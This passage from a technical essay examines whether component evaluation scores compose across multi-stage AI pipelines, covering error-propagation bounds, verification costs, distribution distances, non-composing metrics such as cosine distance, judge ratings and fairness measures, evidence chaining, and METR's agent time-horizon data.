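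A small movement in the embedding doesn't guarantee a small change in meaning either. In the paper's tests, edits that changed the meaning moved the embedding further than edits that preserved the meaning for 98–100% of long passages, but for only 20–30% of short, adversarial questions.

### Why language models may have no useful gain

Suppose a component extracts a company's profit from a passage of 1,000 words, and we measure the distance between two passages by the share of words that differ. Replacing "million" with "billion" changes the passage by only 0.001 but makes the extracted profit a thousand times larger. The component's gain, the most it can multiply a distance, is finite because text changes in whole tokens (words or pieces of words), so there is a smallest possible change. But the gain is too large to give a useful bound.

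Thresholds make the gain infinite when distances can be arbitrarily small, as they can between embeddings. If retrieval accepts passages with a similarity of at least 0.8, a change from 0.7999 to 0.8001 admits a new passage, and so would a change a million times smaller that still crossed 0.8. Retrieval that returns the five best passages has the same problem when the fifth and sixth are almost tied.

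Sampling is another obstacle. If a model gives different outputs for the same input, no finite gain can bound the distance between those outputs, because the distance between the inputs is zero.

*What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* avoids the infinite gain that a jump would cause by adding a slack ξₖ, which gives eₖ ≤ εₖ + ξₖ + Lₖeₖ₋₁. Suppose a tiny change in the query can replace one of five retrieved passages. The old and new lists then share four of their six distinct passages, so the distance between them is 1/3 if we measure it as the fraction of passages that appear in only one list. With a slack of 1/3 and later gains of 1, this bound can't guarantee a final error below 1/3. Adding slack often makes the guarantee too weak to be useful.

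Even a finite gain is hard to measure. A developer can try many pairs of inputs and record the largest ratio, but an untried pair might have a larger one.

The same paper's measurements show that the ratio of output difference to input difference can be misleadingly low when the inputs are already far apart. It tested four published literature-review pipelines twice on each task, first with their own search and then with the search restricted to a supplied list of papers. The inputs to the two runs differed by 0.74 to 1.00 on a scale that ends at 1. The outputs couldn't differ by more than 1 either, so no ratio could have exceeded about 1.35. In 118 pairs of runs, the 95th percentile of the ratio was 0.890 and the largest was 0.967, so no pipeline seemed to enlarge differences. In an in-house agent whose stages could start from more similar inputs, the writing stage had a ratio of 1.74.

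The result also depended on how the paper compared reports. In another test of 100 runs, the difference grew in 62 when the paper compared full reports, but in none when it cut them to a common length first.

### The cost of auditing a long chain

Gains also affect how much data some audits need. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) studies calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Here, L limits how quickly the gap can change as the confidence changes. If the gap can change quickly, an auditor has to divide the answers into narrow bands of confidence, and each band needs enough answers to estimate the gap there.

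Up to a constant, estimating the calibration error to within δ takes L × (error rate)/δ³ labelled answers. With L = 1, an error rate of 10% and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 800.

For a chain of K steps, Wang shows that the system's L is at most the product of the steps' constants, plus 1. If each step has a constant of 2, the product for ten steps is 1,024, and the 800 answers become about 819,000. With twenty steps, the number of answers is multiplied by more than a million. For stages such as retrieval and tool use, Wang sets L to infinity and concludes that no amount of data makes end-to-end verification feasible.

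The derivation gives only an upper bound on the system's L, so exponential growth is the worst case. Wang measured a constant of 3.05 for a real two-stage pipeline and 1.41 for a single model. This is some evidence that chaining raises the constant, but one two-stage pipeline can't show that the growth is exponential. The tests with up to five stages used synthetic data.

Wang also proves that L drops out of the formula if the auditor can choose which confidence levels to test. An auditor who only wants to know how often the final answer is right doesn't need L. The 299 correct runs that certify 99% reliability are enough for a chain of any length, with or without retrieval.

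### Comparing distributions

For stages that sample their outputs, we can compare the distribution of actual outputs with the distribution a reference system would produce. Standard distances between distributions satisfy the triangle inequality, so the recursion still works. But whether the developer needs to know any gains depends on which distance is used.

Total variation distance never grows when two distributions pass through the same stage. If two input distributions are 0.1 apart, we can pair their samples so that 90% of the pairs are identical. If the stage makes the same random choices for both members of a pair, identical inputs give identical outputs, so at least 90% of the output pairs match and the output distributions are at most 0.1 apart. This argument works for thresholds, top-five retrieval and language models because it depends only on whether paired values are the same.

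The gain is therefore at most 1 for every stage, and the local errors simply add:

final distance ≤ initial distance + ε₁ + … + εₘ.

Here εₖ is the total variation distance between the stage's output and the reference output on the same input, averaged over reference inputs. If every input has one correct output, εₖ is the stage's failure rate on correct inputs, and the sum is the same as in the first-failure argument. With failure rates of 5%, 10%, 1% and 3%, the distance at the end is at most 0.19, so the probability of any event differs from its reference value by at most 19 percentage points.

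Total variation ignores the size of an error. If extraction always returns 412.1 million instead of 412 million, the distance is 1, the largest possible. If it drops a digit and returns 41.2 million on 1% of questions, and is right on the rest, the distance is only 0.01.

The Wasserstein distance does depend on the size of the errors. It is the smallest average distance we would have to move outputs to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.1 million for the constant small error and 3.7 million for the rare large one, which is closer to how a user would rank them. But it can grow along the pipeline. If a later stage flags profits above 412.05 million, the constant error of 0.1 million changes the result every time. The Wasserstein recursion therefore needs gains, which are difficult to find.

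It also guarantees only the average error. An average error of 0.1 million allows up to 10% of answers to be off by 1 million.

### Replacing one stage

*What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* uses the Wasserstein recursion to bound how far a pipeline's final output could move when a developer replaces a component. This substitution bound compares two pipelines, A and B, stage by stage. At each stage, the comparison includes B's stage running on A's input, which separates the effect of changing the stage from the effect of changing its input.

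Suppose a new extraction model gives outputs within 0.05 of the old model's on the same passages. If the calculation stage has a gain of 1.5 and the writing stage has a gain of 1, the final output moves by at most 0.075. If the writing stage also has a slack of 0.1 because it cuts off long inputs, the bound rises to 0.175. The slack counts even though the writing stage hasn't changed, because a small change in its input might move a sentence past the cut-off.

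The paper takes the 0.05 as a maximum over all inputs the stage might receive. Its proof requires only the average over the inputs that A's earlier stages produce, which is easier to estimate. But that average is specific to one pipeline and may change when the developer replaces an earlier stage.

*What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* tests this bound only on synthetic chains, because researchers can't restart published pipelines midway. The chains have four stages and are built from human-written reviews. The experiments vary how many papers retrieval finds, how many claims survive and how the sections are ordered. All distances run from 0 to 1.

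| After stage | Observed distance | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.605 | 0.744 |
| Synthesis | 0.347 | 0.891 |
| Organisation | 0.261 | 0.981 |
| Writing | 0.685 | 3.378 |

The bound held on 95% of chains at the retrieval stage and on all of them at later stages. But after the writing stage it was above 1, so it excluded nothing, and after the organisation stage it excluded almost nothing. The observed distance fell across the two middle stages while the bound rose, because the bound allows for the worst possible response by each stage to the difference it receives.

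### Finding the worst case from data

A developer can avoid using gains by looking for the worst input distribution at every stage. *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (Reeb, Patel and colleagues, 2023) presents a method of this kind for industrial systems such as cars. Engineers in this setting have a simulation of the whole system and measurements of each real component, but no measurements of the assembled system. They want an upper limit on how often the real system will fail.

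The method has four steps:

1. Run the simulation and record every intermediate signal.
2. Measure or bound the distance between the simulated inputs and the inputs expected in real use.
3. For each component, take its recorded pairs of inputs and outputs and give each pair a weight. Among all weightings whose inputs are close enough to the simulated ones, find the weighting whose outputs differ most from the simulated outputs. That difference limits the inputs considered for the next component.
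4. After the last component, find the highest failure rate that any output distribution within the final limit could have.

The main distance is maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages that two distributions give to a family of smooth functions. Reeb and colleagues reject total variation, saying that nobody can estimate it reliably from samples. Estimating it is a real problem when comparing two sets of measurements, but less so for extraction, where people can mark each output as right or wrong.

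Step 3 can give a tighter limit than a gain does, because a gain has to cover every pair of inputs and Step 3 covers only distributions near the simulated one. But the method needs recorded inputs that cover everything the component will receive. For components with random outputs, it also needs the distribution of outputs at each recorded input. If an important kind of input is missing from the records, no weighting can include it, so the final limit may be too low.

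Reeb and colleagues tested the method on eight standard problems whose true failure rate they had set to 1%, using accurate and inaccurate simulations, with and without a shift in the inputs. The method's upper bound on the failure rate was below the true rate in only 2 of 160 runs. A Clopper–Pearson bound calculated from the simulation alone was too low in up to 67.5% of the runs in a single configuration, and a bound that used a second model to estimate the simulation's error was too low in up to 75%.

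The comparison favours their method because neither alternative allows for shifted inputs. But it still shows that a test on simulated inputs can be badly misleading.

The limits were often very loose. For systems that failed 1% of the time, the average limits ranged from 1.1% to 93%. Splitting a problem into components loosened some of the limits. With an accurate simulation and no shift, the limit for one problem was 1.1% when it was treated as a single component and 8.9% when it was split into five. The limit rose from 23% to 36% for another problem and fell from 20% to 18% for a third.

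Reeb and colleagues say the limits are usually too high for safety approval but could serve as a check before expensive road tests. Their method handles about 1,000 measurements per component, and they leave feedback loops to future work. Their test problems had at most 16 input numbers, so applying the method to documents would go far beyond what they tested.

### How much real pipelines drift

Measurements of working language-model pipelines show changes both growing and shrinking between stages. Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, recorded more than 8,200 runs of three systems: two commercial assistants, called P and Q, and a public question-answering chain. For each connection between stages, they divided the change in the later stage's output by the change in the earlier stage's, and averaged the ratios.

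| System | Connection | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| P | Query rewriter to document search | 1.13 |
| P | Document search to planner | 0.30 |
| Q | Fast planning model to reranker | 9.02 |
| Q | Reranker to answer generator | 0.34 |
| Public chain | First query to second query | 3.23 |
| Public chain | Second retrieval to answer | 0.28 |

In all three systems, large changes arose in the middle of the pipeline, but the stage that wrote the answer often reduced them. This is plausible because two different sets of passages can contain the same answer.

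A gain is the largest possible ratio, and an average can be far below it, so these average ratios aren't gains. In the two connections of system P with average ratios above 1, most pairs of runs had ratios below 1, but the largest ratio was about 7. Putting 1.13 into the error recursion would give an estimate of typical drift rather than a bound on the error.

Some ratios may also reflect a stage's own randomness. The figures for Q come from repeated runs on the same input. If the planning model's output hardly changes but the reranker's output varies anyway, the ratio is large even though the planning model didn't cause the variation. In the recursion, that variation belongs in the local error.

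Nilayam and Nayak tested whether ratios multiply along a path. From the rewriter to the final answer in system P, the product of the ratios was 0.356 and the measured ratio was 0.366. From the stage that classifies the user's message, the product was 0.916 and the measured ratio was 0.879. They conclude that multiplying the ratios is accurate to about 4%.

The agreement between the predicted and measured values for the rewriter is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prediction uses only one of the three routes by which changes in the rewriter's output can reach the answer. Multiplying the reported ratios along each route gives 0.356, 0.353 and 0.317. If the effects added up, the total would be 1.03, almost three times the measured value. The message classifier is a fairer test because it has only one route to the answer, but it is a single case.

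Small changes also made the pipelines take different paths, for example by using another tool or planning an extra round. When system P answered the same question twice, it made different branching decisions in 12.9% of pairs, although the models ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. When Nilayam and Nayak changed the rewriter's prompt, the figure rose to 37.5%. (The questions in that test were ones they had chosen for being close to a boundary, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

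They found no path changes when the rewriter's output moved by less than about 0.25, but they had few observations below 0.4, so the true threshold could be lower. In a typical case near the boundary, the rewriter's output changed by 0.225 and the search results by 0.367. The planner's output then changed by only 0.01, but that change included a different value in the field that selects the next step. A distance that gives this field little weight can therefore be small even when the pipeline is about to take a different path.

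The public chain has no branches, so both runs in each of its 1,500 pairs took the same path, although their values still drifted. For a pipeline with branches, a developer could apply the error recursion only to runs that follow the same path as the reference run, and count every other run as a failure. If 12.9% of runs took a different path, the distance bound would hold for at least the other 87.1%.

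## Which common evaluation scores do not compose?

Bounds on how errors grow along a pipeline rely on the triangle inequality, which requires the direct distance between two things to be no longer than a detour through a third. Some of the most common evaluation scores don't compose because they violate this inequality, and others because they measure something the next stage doesn't depend on.

### Cosine distance

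Developers often compare texts by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for embeddings at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

Suppose one stage turns an embedding by 45 degrees, and the next stage turns it another 45 degrees in the same direction. Each turn moves the embedding a cosine distance of 1 − cos 45° = 0.293, and the two distances add up to 0.586. But the final embedding is at right angles to the original, so its cosine distance from the original is 1.

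The sum of cosine distances falls even further below the total distance when there are many small turns, because cosine distance grows roughly with the square of a small angle. Ten turns of 5 degrees add up to 0.038, but the combined 50-degree turn has a distance of 0.357. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) explains that any measure that starts at zero and rises ever more steeply with the angle violates the triangle inequality, while one that rises at a constant or slowing rate satisfies it.

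Angular distance, which is the angle itself, rises steadily, so two turns of 45 degrees never add up to more than 90. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, converts this into a rule for similarities. If two steps have similarities a and b, neither of them negative, the similarity between the start and the end is at least

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Two handoffs with a similarity of 0.9 therefore guarantee 0.62, not the 0.8 that we'd get by adding cosine distances. Three guarantee 0.22, and four don't even guarantee a positive similarity. (For two steps, the formula also holds when a and b are averages over the same texts, because it is convex.)

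Using angles repairs only the addition. The developer still needs the gain of every later stage.

### Ratings by a language-model judge

Many developers ask a language model to rate outputs, for example from 1 to 5. No rule turns a 4 for retrieval and a 4 for writing into a rating for the pipeline, because the two ratings can reflect different kinds of faults. The model might give retrieval a 4 because one of five passages is irrelevant, and give writing a 4 because the answer is correct but clumsy.

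The ratings are also unstable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate each response ten times with different random seeds, and at least one rating in five differed from the most common rating for that response. Averaging repeated ratings would reduce this noise. The paper also found that judges rate most responses generously and so produce many ties, which averaging wouldn't fix.

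Judges that compare two outputs have a problem closer to a violation of the triangle inequality. *TrustJudge* (2025) formally defines several contradictions. A judge may score A above B but not prefer A when comparing them directly. It may also rate A tied with B and B tied with C, but prefer A to C.

Suppose a developer uses such a judge to compare the text before and after each of four stages, and every comparison is a tie. The final text may still be clearly worse than the original, even if the judge is perfectly consistent. For example, if the judge overlooks any single missing detail and each stage drops one, the final text lacks four. A developer who knew that the judge never overlooks more than one missing detail could conclude that at most four are missing, but language-model judges don't come with a known threshold.

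*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes two measures of consistency. One checks whether a judge's verdict reverses when the two answers swap places. The other counts the fewest verdicts that would have to change for them all to fit a single ranking. But even a judge with perfect scores on both would provide only a ranking, not a measure of how far apart two answers are.

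*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that such measures can make judges look worse than they are, because the comparisons that most affect the measures are often the ones that matter least for recovering the ranking people would give. A judge that contradicts itself about nearly equal answers may still rank five extraction models correctly. This is a good defence of using judges to choose between versions of a component, but a weaker one of using them on a pipeline, where small differences can accumulate.

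Developers can still get scores that compose from a judge if they ask it for a pass or a fail and have people check a sample of its verdicts on real pipeline inputs. They can then estimate each stage's success rate and apply the Fréchet bounds to those estimates.

### Averages that hide what matters downstream

An extraction model can score higher than another and still lead to worse final answers. Suppose extraction fills in five fields for each of 100 questions: two profits, two years and a currency. Model A gets 20 of the 500 fields wrong, all of them 2024 profits, while Model B gets 40 wrong, all of them currencies.

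| | Fields right | Growth rates right | 2025 profits right, with currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 80% | 100% |
| Model B | 92% | 100% | 60% |

Model B is better for growth rates because the currency cancels out when both profits are in the same currency. Model A is better if users ask for the 2025 profit. No score computed from the fields alone can rank the models correctly for both uses.

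F1, another common score, doesn't help. It combines precision (the share of returned values that are right) and recall (the share of true values that the model finds). Both models fill in every field, so their F1 scores are also 96% and 92%. A developer could give more weight to the fields that affect the final answer, but the right weights depend on the later stages and on what users ask.

The average does provide a weak guarantee. If 4% of fields are wrong and each question has five fields, at most 20% of questions have a wrong field. Model A reaches this limit because its errors fall on 20 different questions.

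Averages can also hide changes between versions. If half the items improve by 20 points and the other half get worse by 20 points, the average stays the same. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an example from a published dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median change in the average score was about 0.7 points, but the median of the average change per item was about 6.8 points. If the items that got worse are the kind the next stage depends on, the pipeline gets worse even though the component's score is stable.

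### Fairness

Researchers have studied composition more thoroughly for fairness than for most other evaluation criteria. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove that classifiers that are fair in isolation can form an unfair system, and that a careful combination of apparently unfair classifiers can be fair.

They mostly use a definition called individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances. A metric D assigns each pair of people u and v a number D(u, v) between 0 and 1 that represents how different they are for the task. A classifier that accepts or rejects people is individually fair if, for every pair, their chances of acceptance differ by at most D(u, v), which means the classifier has a gain of at most 1.

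The metric has to be specific to the task, because two people may be equally qualified for a job but differ in their ability to repay a loan. Dwork and Ilvento assume somebody has supplied the metric, and call the need for one the main practical barrier to using the definition.

If later stages receive only a fair classifier's output, the system stays fair, because further processing can't increase total variation distance. Fairness can fail when several classifiers assess the same person.

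Suppose an applicant has to pass two screens that decide independently. Applicant u passes each with probability 0.9 and applicant v with probability 0.5. If D(u, v) is 0.4, each screen treats the pair fairly. But u passes both with probability 0.81 and v with probability 0.25. The difference is 0.56, which exceeds D(u, v), so the system treats the pair unfairly.

The same can happen when one acceptance is enough. In an example from Dwork and Ilvento, two colleges each accept one student with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.01, and D is 0.49. The students' chances of at least one offer are 0.75 and about 0.02, a difference of 0.73.

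Two classifiers each independently accept u with probability p and v with probability q. Requiring both to accept multiplies the gap between u's and v's chances of acceptance by p + q, and requiring only one to accept multiplies it by 2 − (p + q). Unless p + q = 1, one of these rules widens the gap and the other narrows it.

Dwork and Ilvento give a condition under which requiring at least one acceptance is fair. If a set of classifiers is already fair in this sense and gives everyone at least a 50% chance of an acceptance, adding another fair classifier that also accepts everyone with probability at least 50% keeps the system fair. The existing set and the new classifier each reject people at most half the time, so a difference in one affects the final outcome at most half the time. Each can therefore contribute at most half of D, and the total is at most D.

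By the same argument, two screens in series are fair if nobody has more than a 50% chance of passing either one. A pipeline in which every stage rejects each person at least half the time would rarely be useful.

Classifiers that are each fair can also produce unfair results when their tasks compete. Suppose a website has one advertising slot, and a grocery advertiser outbids an employer whenever both bid. The employer bids for two equally qualified people with probability 0.8 each. The grocery advertiser bids for the first person with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.2. The first person sees the job advertisement with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

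Dwork and Ilvento's remedy is for the website to choose an advertiser at random before it considers the person, and then let only that advertiser decide. If each advertiser has a 50% chance of being chosen, both people see the job advertisement with probability 40%. However, the slot is empty more often. For the first person, the chance that it contains an advertisement falls from 92% to 70%.

Fairness definitions that compare averages between groups can also fail to compose. Suppose a college accepts everyone in group B with probability 0.75, half of group A with probability 1, and the other half with probability 0.5. The average is 0.75 for both groups. If everyone applies to two such colleges that decide independently, 93.75% of group B get at least one offer but only 87.5% of group A do. This happens because an applicant's chance of two rejections is the square of their chance of one,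 and an average doesn't determine the average of a square. Shared difficulty matters for redundant components for the same reason.

### Fairness in pipelines

*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017), which came a year before Dwork and Ilvento's paper, studies decisions made in stages, such as choosing whom to interview and then whom to hire. It uses an approximate form of equal opportunity, which compares the chances of qualified people in different groups. It shows that a pipeline can be unfair even when every stage is fair, and identifies circumstances in which fair stages do give a fair pipeline.

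If n fair classifiers for one task judge each person independently, they can't create a difference larger than n times D. But *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) shows that even two stages can be arbitrarily unfair if the later one judges people as part of a group.

Suppose equally qualified applicants form ten teams, and a company hires one team at random. Everyone has a 10% chance, so hiring is fair. The company then gives every member of the hired team a bonus if it is team 7, and gives no bonuses otherwise. Members of the same team always get the same treatment, so the bonus stage passes a test that compares people only within a team. But whether a hired person gets a bonus depends entirely on their team, even though all the applicants are equally qualified.

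Testing the whole pipeline could detect this. But Dwork and colleagues point out that the company can't learn from such a test how to design each stage, and would have to repeat it whenever the bonus policy changed. They propose declaring in advance which scoring rules the later stage may use, and designing the hiring stage to be fair with all of them. In particular, the hiring stage should give similar people similar chances of joining each kind of team. This is in effect a contract whose only assumption is that the later rule is on the declared list.

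*Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025) describes a bank in which one AI component checks identities and assigns a money-laundering risk score, and another uses that score to set credit lines. An auditor might find that the credit component treats everyone with the same score alike, but miss that the scores are biased. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that auditors have to analyse such systems as a whole, including the people and procedures around the software.

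*Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues that correcting one component can make the final output fair. It reports that changing only the reranker, which reorders retrieved documents before a language model uses them, made the final output less unfair. It avoids changing the retriever because later stages can't recover a document that the retriever leaves out.

### From a benchmark to a reviewed decision

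People also chain the results of separate studies, but Reynolds argues that good evidence for each step doesn't provide good evidence for the conclusion. For example, a law firm might reason that a model does well on a legal benchmark, so a research tool built on it will draft good memos, and lawyers will catch the remaining mistakes.

In Reynolds's hypothetical example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it is given the relevant text. Lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a tool that searches for its own sources. Both results are true, but the tool misses a controlling case on 20% of requests, and the lawyers' procedure doesn't include a search for missing cases. One fifth of the final memos are therefore seriously defective, and neither study measured this kind of failure.

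Similar cases have occurred in practice. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. The vendors had claimed that their tools avoided hallucination because they relied on trusted sources, but tools from two major vendors hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Reynolds proposes comparing five things wherever one study's conclusion becomes the next study's starting point:

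- the system tested, such as a bare model or a model with a search tool
- the kinds of cases and how they were chosen
- the conditions, such as prompts and instructions to reviewers
- the outcome measured
- the period covered, including the version of the system

If any of these differ, someone needs to provide evidence that the difference doesn't matter. This is much like checking that one contract's guarantee implies the next contract's assumption.

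Even if all five match, the combined prediction may be wrong. Suppose two systems each draft 1,000 memos. The one with the higher benchmark score produces 100 defective drafts, and the other produces 300. Reviewers catch 360 of the 400 defective drafts, or 90%. Applying that rate to both systems predicts that 1% of the first system's final memos and 3% of the second's will be defective. But if the second system's mistakes were all obvious, and the 40 drafts the reviewers missed all had omissions by the first system, the true figures are 4% and 0%. The system with the better benchmark score then produces more defective memos after review.

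To predict the final result, we need the catch rate for each system's defects. The overall rate is enough only if a reviewer is equally likely to catch a defect no matter which system wrote the draft.

Michael Kane, an authority on the validity of educational tests, remarked that "A chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link". Reynolds replies that this assumes the inferences form a chain. If two studies concern different systems or outcomes, we can't use the strength of the weaker one to judge how well they support the conclusion.

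The law firm can avoid most of these problems by testing final memos on its own requests. This would directly test the tool and the review together, so the firm wouldn't need the benchmark result. In Reynolds's illustration, one defect in 200 memos gives a 95% upper limit of 2.35% on the defect rate. That limit would apply only to the type of request, version of the tool and review procedure tested.

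Reynolds concedes that existing theories of validity can already represent all of this. The paper's main contribution is a checklist for evidence that different organisations produce separately, and the paper doesn't test whether evaluators who use the checklist make better predictions.

### What component scores are good for

Different companies often control different parts of an AI system, which makes it harder to study how the parts interact. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, survey the literature on audits of language models and find that most examine either the model and its components separately or the finished application. Audits of separate components miss how the components interact, while audits of applications may detect a problem without showing its cause.

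Neumann and Singh give the example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. The system then files a formal report about what may have been a moment of stress. Each component could have passed its own test. Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur, but it is a reason to inspect the components as well as the final output.

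In *Position*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue for component scores in coding agents. They work at Tessl, a company in this field. An end-to-end score can show that an agent failed, but a developer also needs to know whether to fix the model, the tools, the instructions or the tests. On one leaderboard, the same model scored between 58.0% and 79.8% depending on the software around it. A developer with a low score might therefore replace the model when the problem was elsewhere.

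Component tests can find such problems even when they can't certify the system. Suppose the document pipeline answers 1,000 questions and gets 179 wrong. The developer checks each failed run from the beginning and records the first stage that went wrong:

| First stage to fail | Runs |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | 50 |
| Extraction | 95 |
| Calculation | 9 |
| Writing | 25 |

Extraction is the obvious stage to improve first, but before building a better model for it, the developer can give the later stages correct figures on those 95 questions and count how many final answers become right. If calculation and writing fail as often on these questions as on the others, about 91 answers will be right. The count estimates the most that a better extraction model could gain on these questions, and it takes only 95 partial runs.

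## Do step success rates multiply in long agent runs?

An AI agent that works on one task for hours is a chain in which every stage is the same model. Under the product rule, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.004% chance of getting 1,000 steps right in a row. Researchers have run agents on tasks that take people from a second to more than 20 hours, so long runs are the largest test of the product rule on learned components.

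### The exponential-decay argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has used the product rule to argue that current language models are a dead end. These models write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, this probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.7% for 5,000. His slide included the condition "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

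In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but asks whether errors in real systems are independent and unrecoverable, especially when a verifier guides the model. The formula also assumes that e is the same at every step.

Independence matters least of the three assumptions. As in any pipeline, multiplying the steps' success rates is exact if each rate is conditional on all earlier steps having succeeded. If the corresponding error rates never drop below some fixed positive number, the probability that every step succeeds falls at least exponentially with the number of steps, however the errors depend on each other.

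If the error rate keeps falling from step to step, the probability of completing the run can level off above zero. Suppose the error rate at step i is 1%/i². The rates then add up to less than 1.65%, so the agent completes a run of any length with probability at least 98.3%.

Correcting mistakes can also stop the decay. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake if the work is right, and a 10% chance of correcting it if the work is wrong. After many steps, the work is right 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01) = 91% of the time. Without corrections, it would be right only 0.7% of the time after 500 steps. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* argues that models that reason in writing can correct themselves this way, because they can write down a wrong answer, detect the mistake and replace it.

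LeCun's formula still holds in such cases if e counts only the errors that the model never corrects. But then nobody can estimate e by counting the mistakes in a transcript, and e might be far smaller than the rate of visible mistakes.

### A half-life for agents

The best-known data on long runs come from METR, a research non-profit. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

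Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need. It then completes a task of length t with probability

S(t) = e^(−λt),

where λ is the hazard. This would happen if a task consisted of many small subtasks, all of which had to succeed.

The model predicts how far apart the two horizons are. Setting S(t) to 0.5 gives a 50% horizon of −ln(0.5)/λ, and setting it to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of −ln(0.8)/λ. The hazard cancels when we divide, so for every agent

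80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322.

As a rough check, if each of three stretches in a row has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8³ ≈ 51%. By the same formula, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first results, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered the ratio of 0.25 close enough to the predicted 0.32, given how noisy the data were. But Kwa and colleagues report that models' 80% horizons are generally four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which gives ratios between 0.17 and 0.25, all below the prediction.

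The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's original suite of 170 tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change during a task:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

Here s sets the scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls during the task if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model. Its value was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. He concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

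This persuaded Ord to give up the constant-hazard model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The Weibull curve predicts a ratio of 0.322^(1/κ), which is 0.15 when κ is 0.6 and 0.05 when κ is 0.37. Opus 4.5 has a ratio of 0.09, so Ord had expected its κ to be closer to the human value. Hamilton's fit instead gave it a κ like other agents', and Ord wrote that he was puzzled.

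### How much of the ratio comes from the fitted curve

METR doesn't measure the two horizons separately. It fits one curve to all of a model's results and reads both horizons from it. METR (2026), in a March note on modelling assumptions, gives a formula equivalent to

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. The success rate is 80% when (t/h)^β is 1/4, so the ratio of the horizons is (1/4)^(1/β). It depends only on the slope, and a ratio of 0.09 corresponds to a slope of about 0.58.

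The slope is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. Agents occasionally fail tasks that take a person a minute, and a steep curve gives such failures almost no probability. The fitted curve is therefore shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR's procedure also included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, until METR corrected this in March 2026. The figures for Opus 4.5 on the original suite predate that correction.

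METR's note compares several ways of analyzing the results for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a larger suite of 228 tasks. Some of the horizons below are calculated from the percentage changes it reports.

| Treatment | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard curve | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 h | over 2 h | at least 0.22 |
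| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.17 |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | 0.19 |

The second row shows that failures on the shortest tasks, which are weak evidence about long runs, account for more than half of the difference between 0.10 and 0.32. The row is not meant as a way to score the model.

The correction for noise matters because people's times vary widely. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. These errors mix up long and short tasks, which makes the curve look shallower than it is. METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

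The shared-slope row is the most informative, because that version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any other that METR tried. The unusually low ratios of the Opus models may therefore come mostly from estimating a separate slope for each model from too few tasks. The shared slope gives every model the same ratio by construction, and that ratio, 0.19, is still well below the 0.32 that a constant hazard predicts.

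A single model's ratio is weak evidence because the horizon estimates are uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the original suite had a lower end of 1 hour 49 minutes (METR, 2026, January note on the limits of its metric) and an upper end 4.4 times the estimate (METR, 2026, announcement of the larger suite). The larger suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest.

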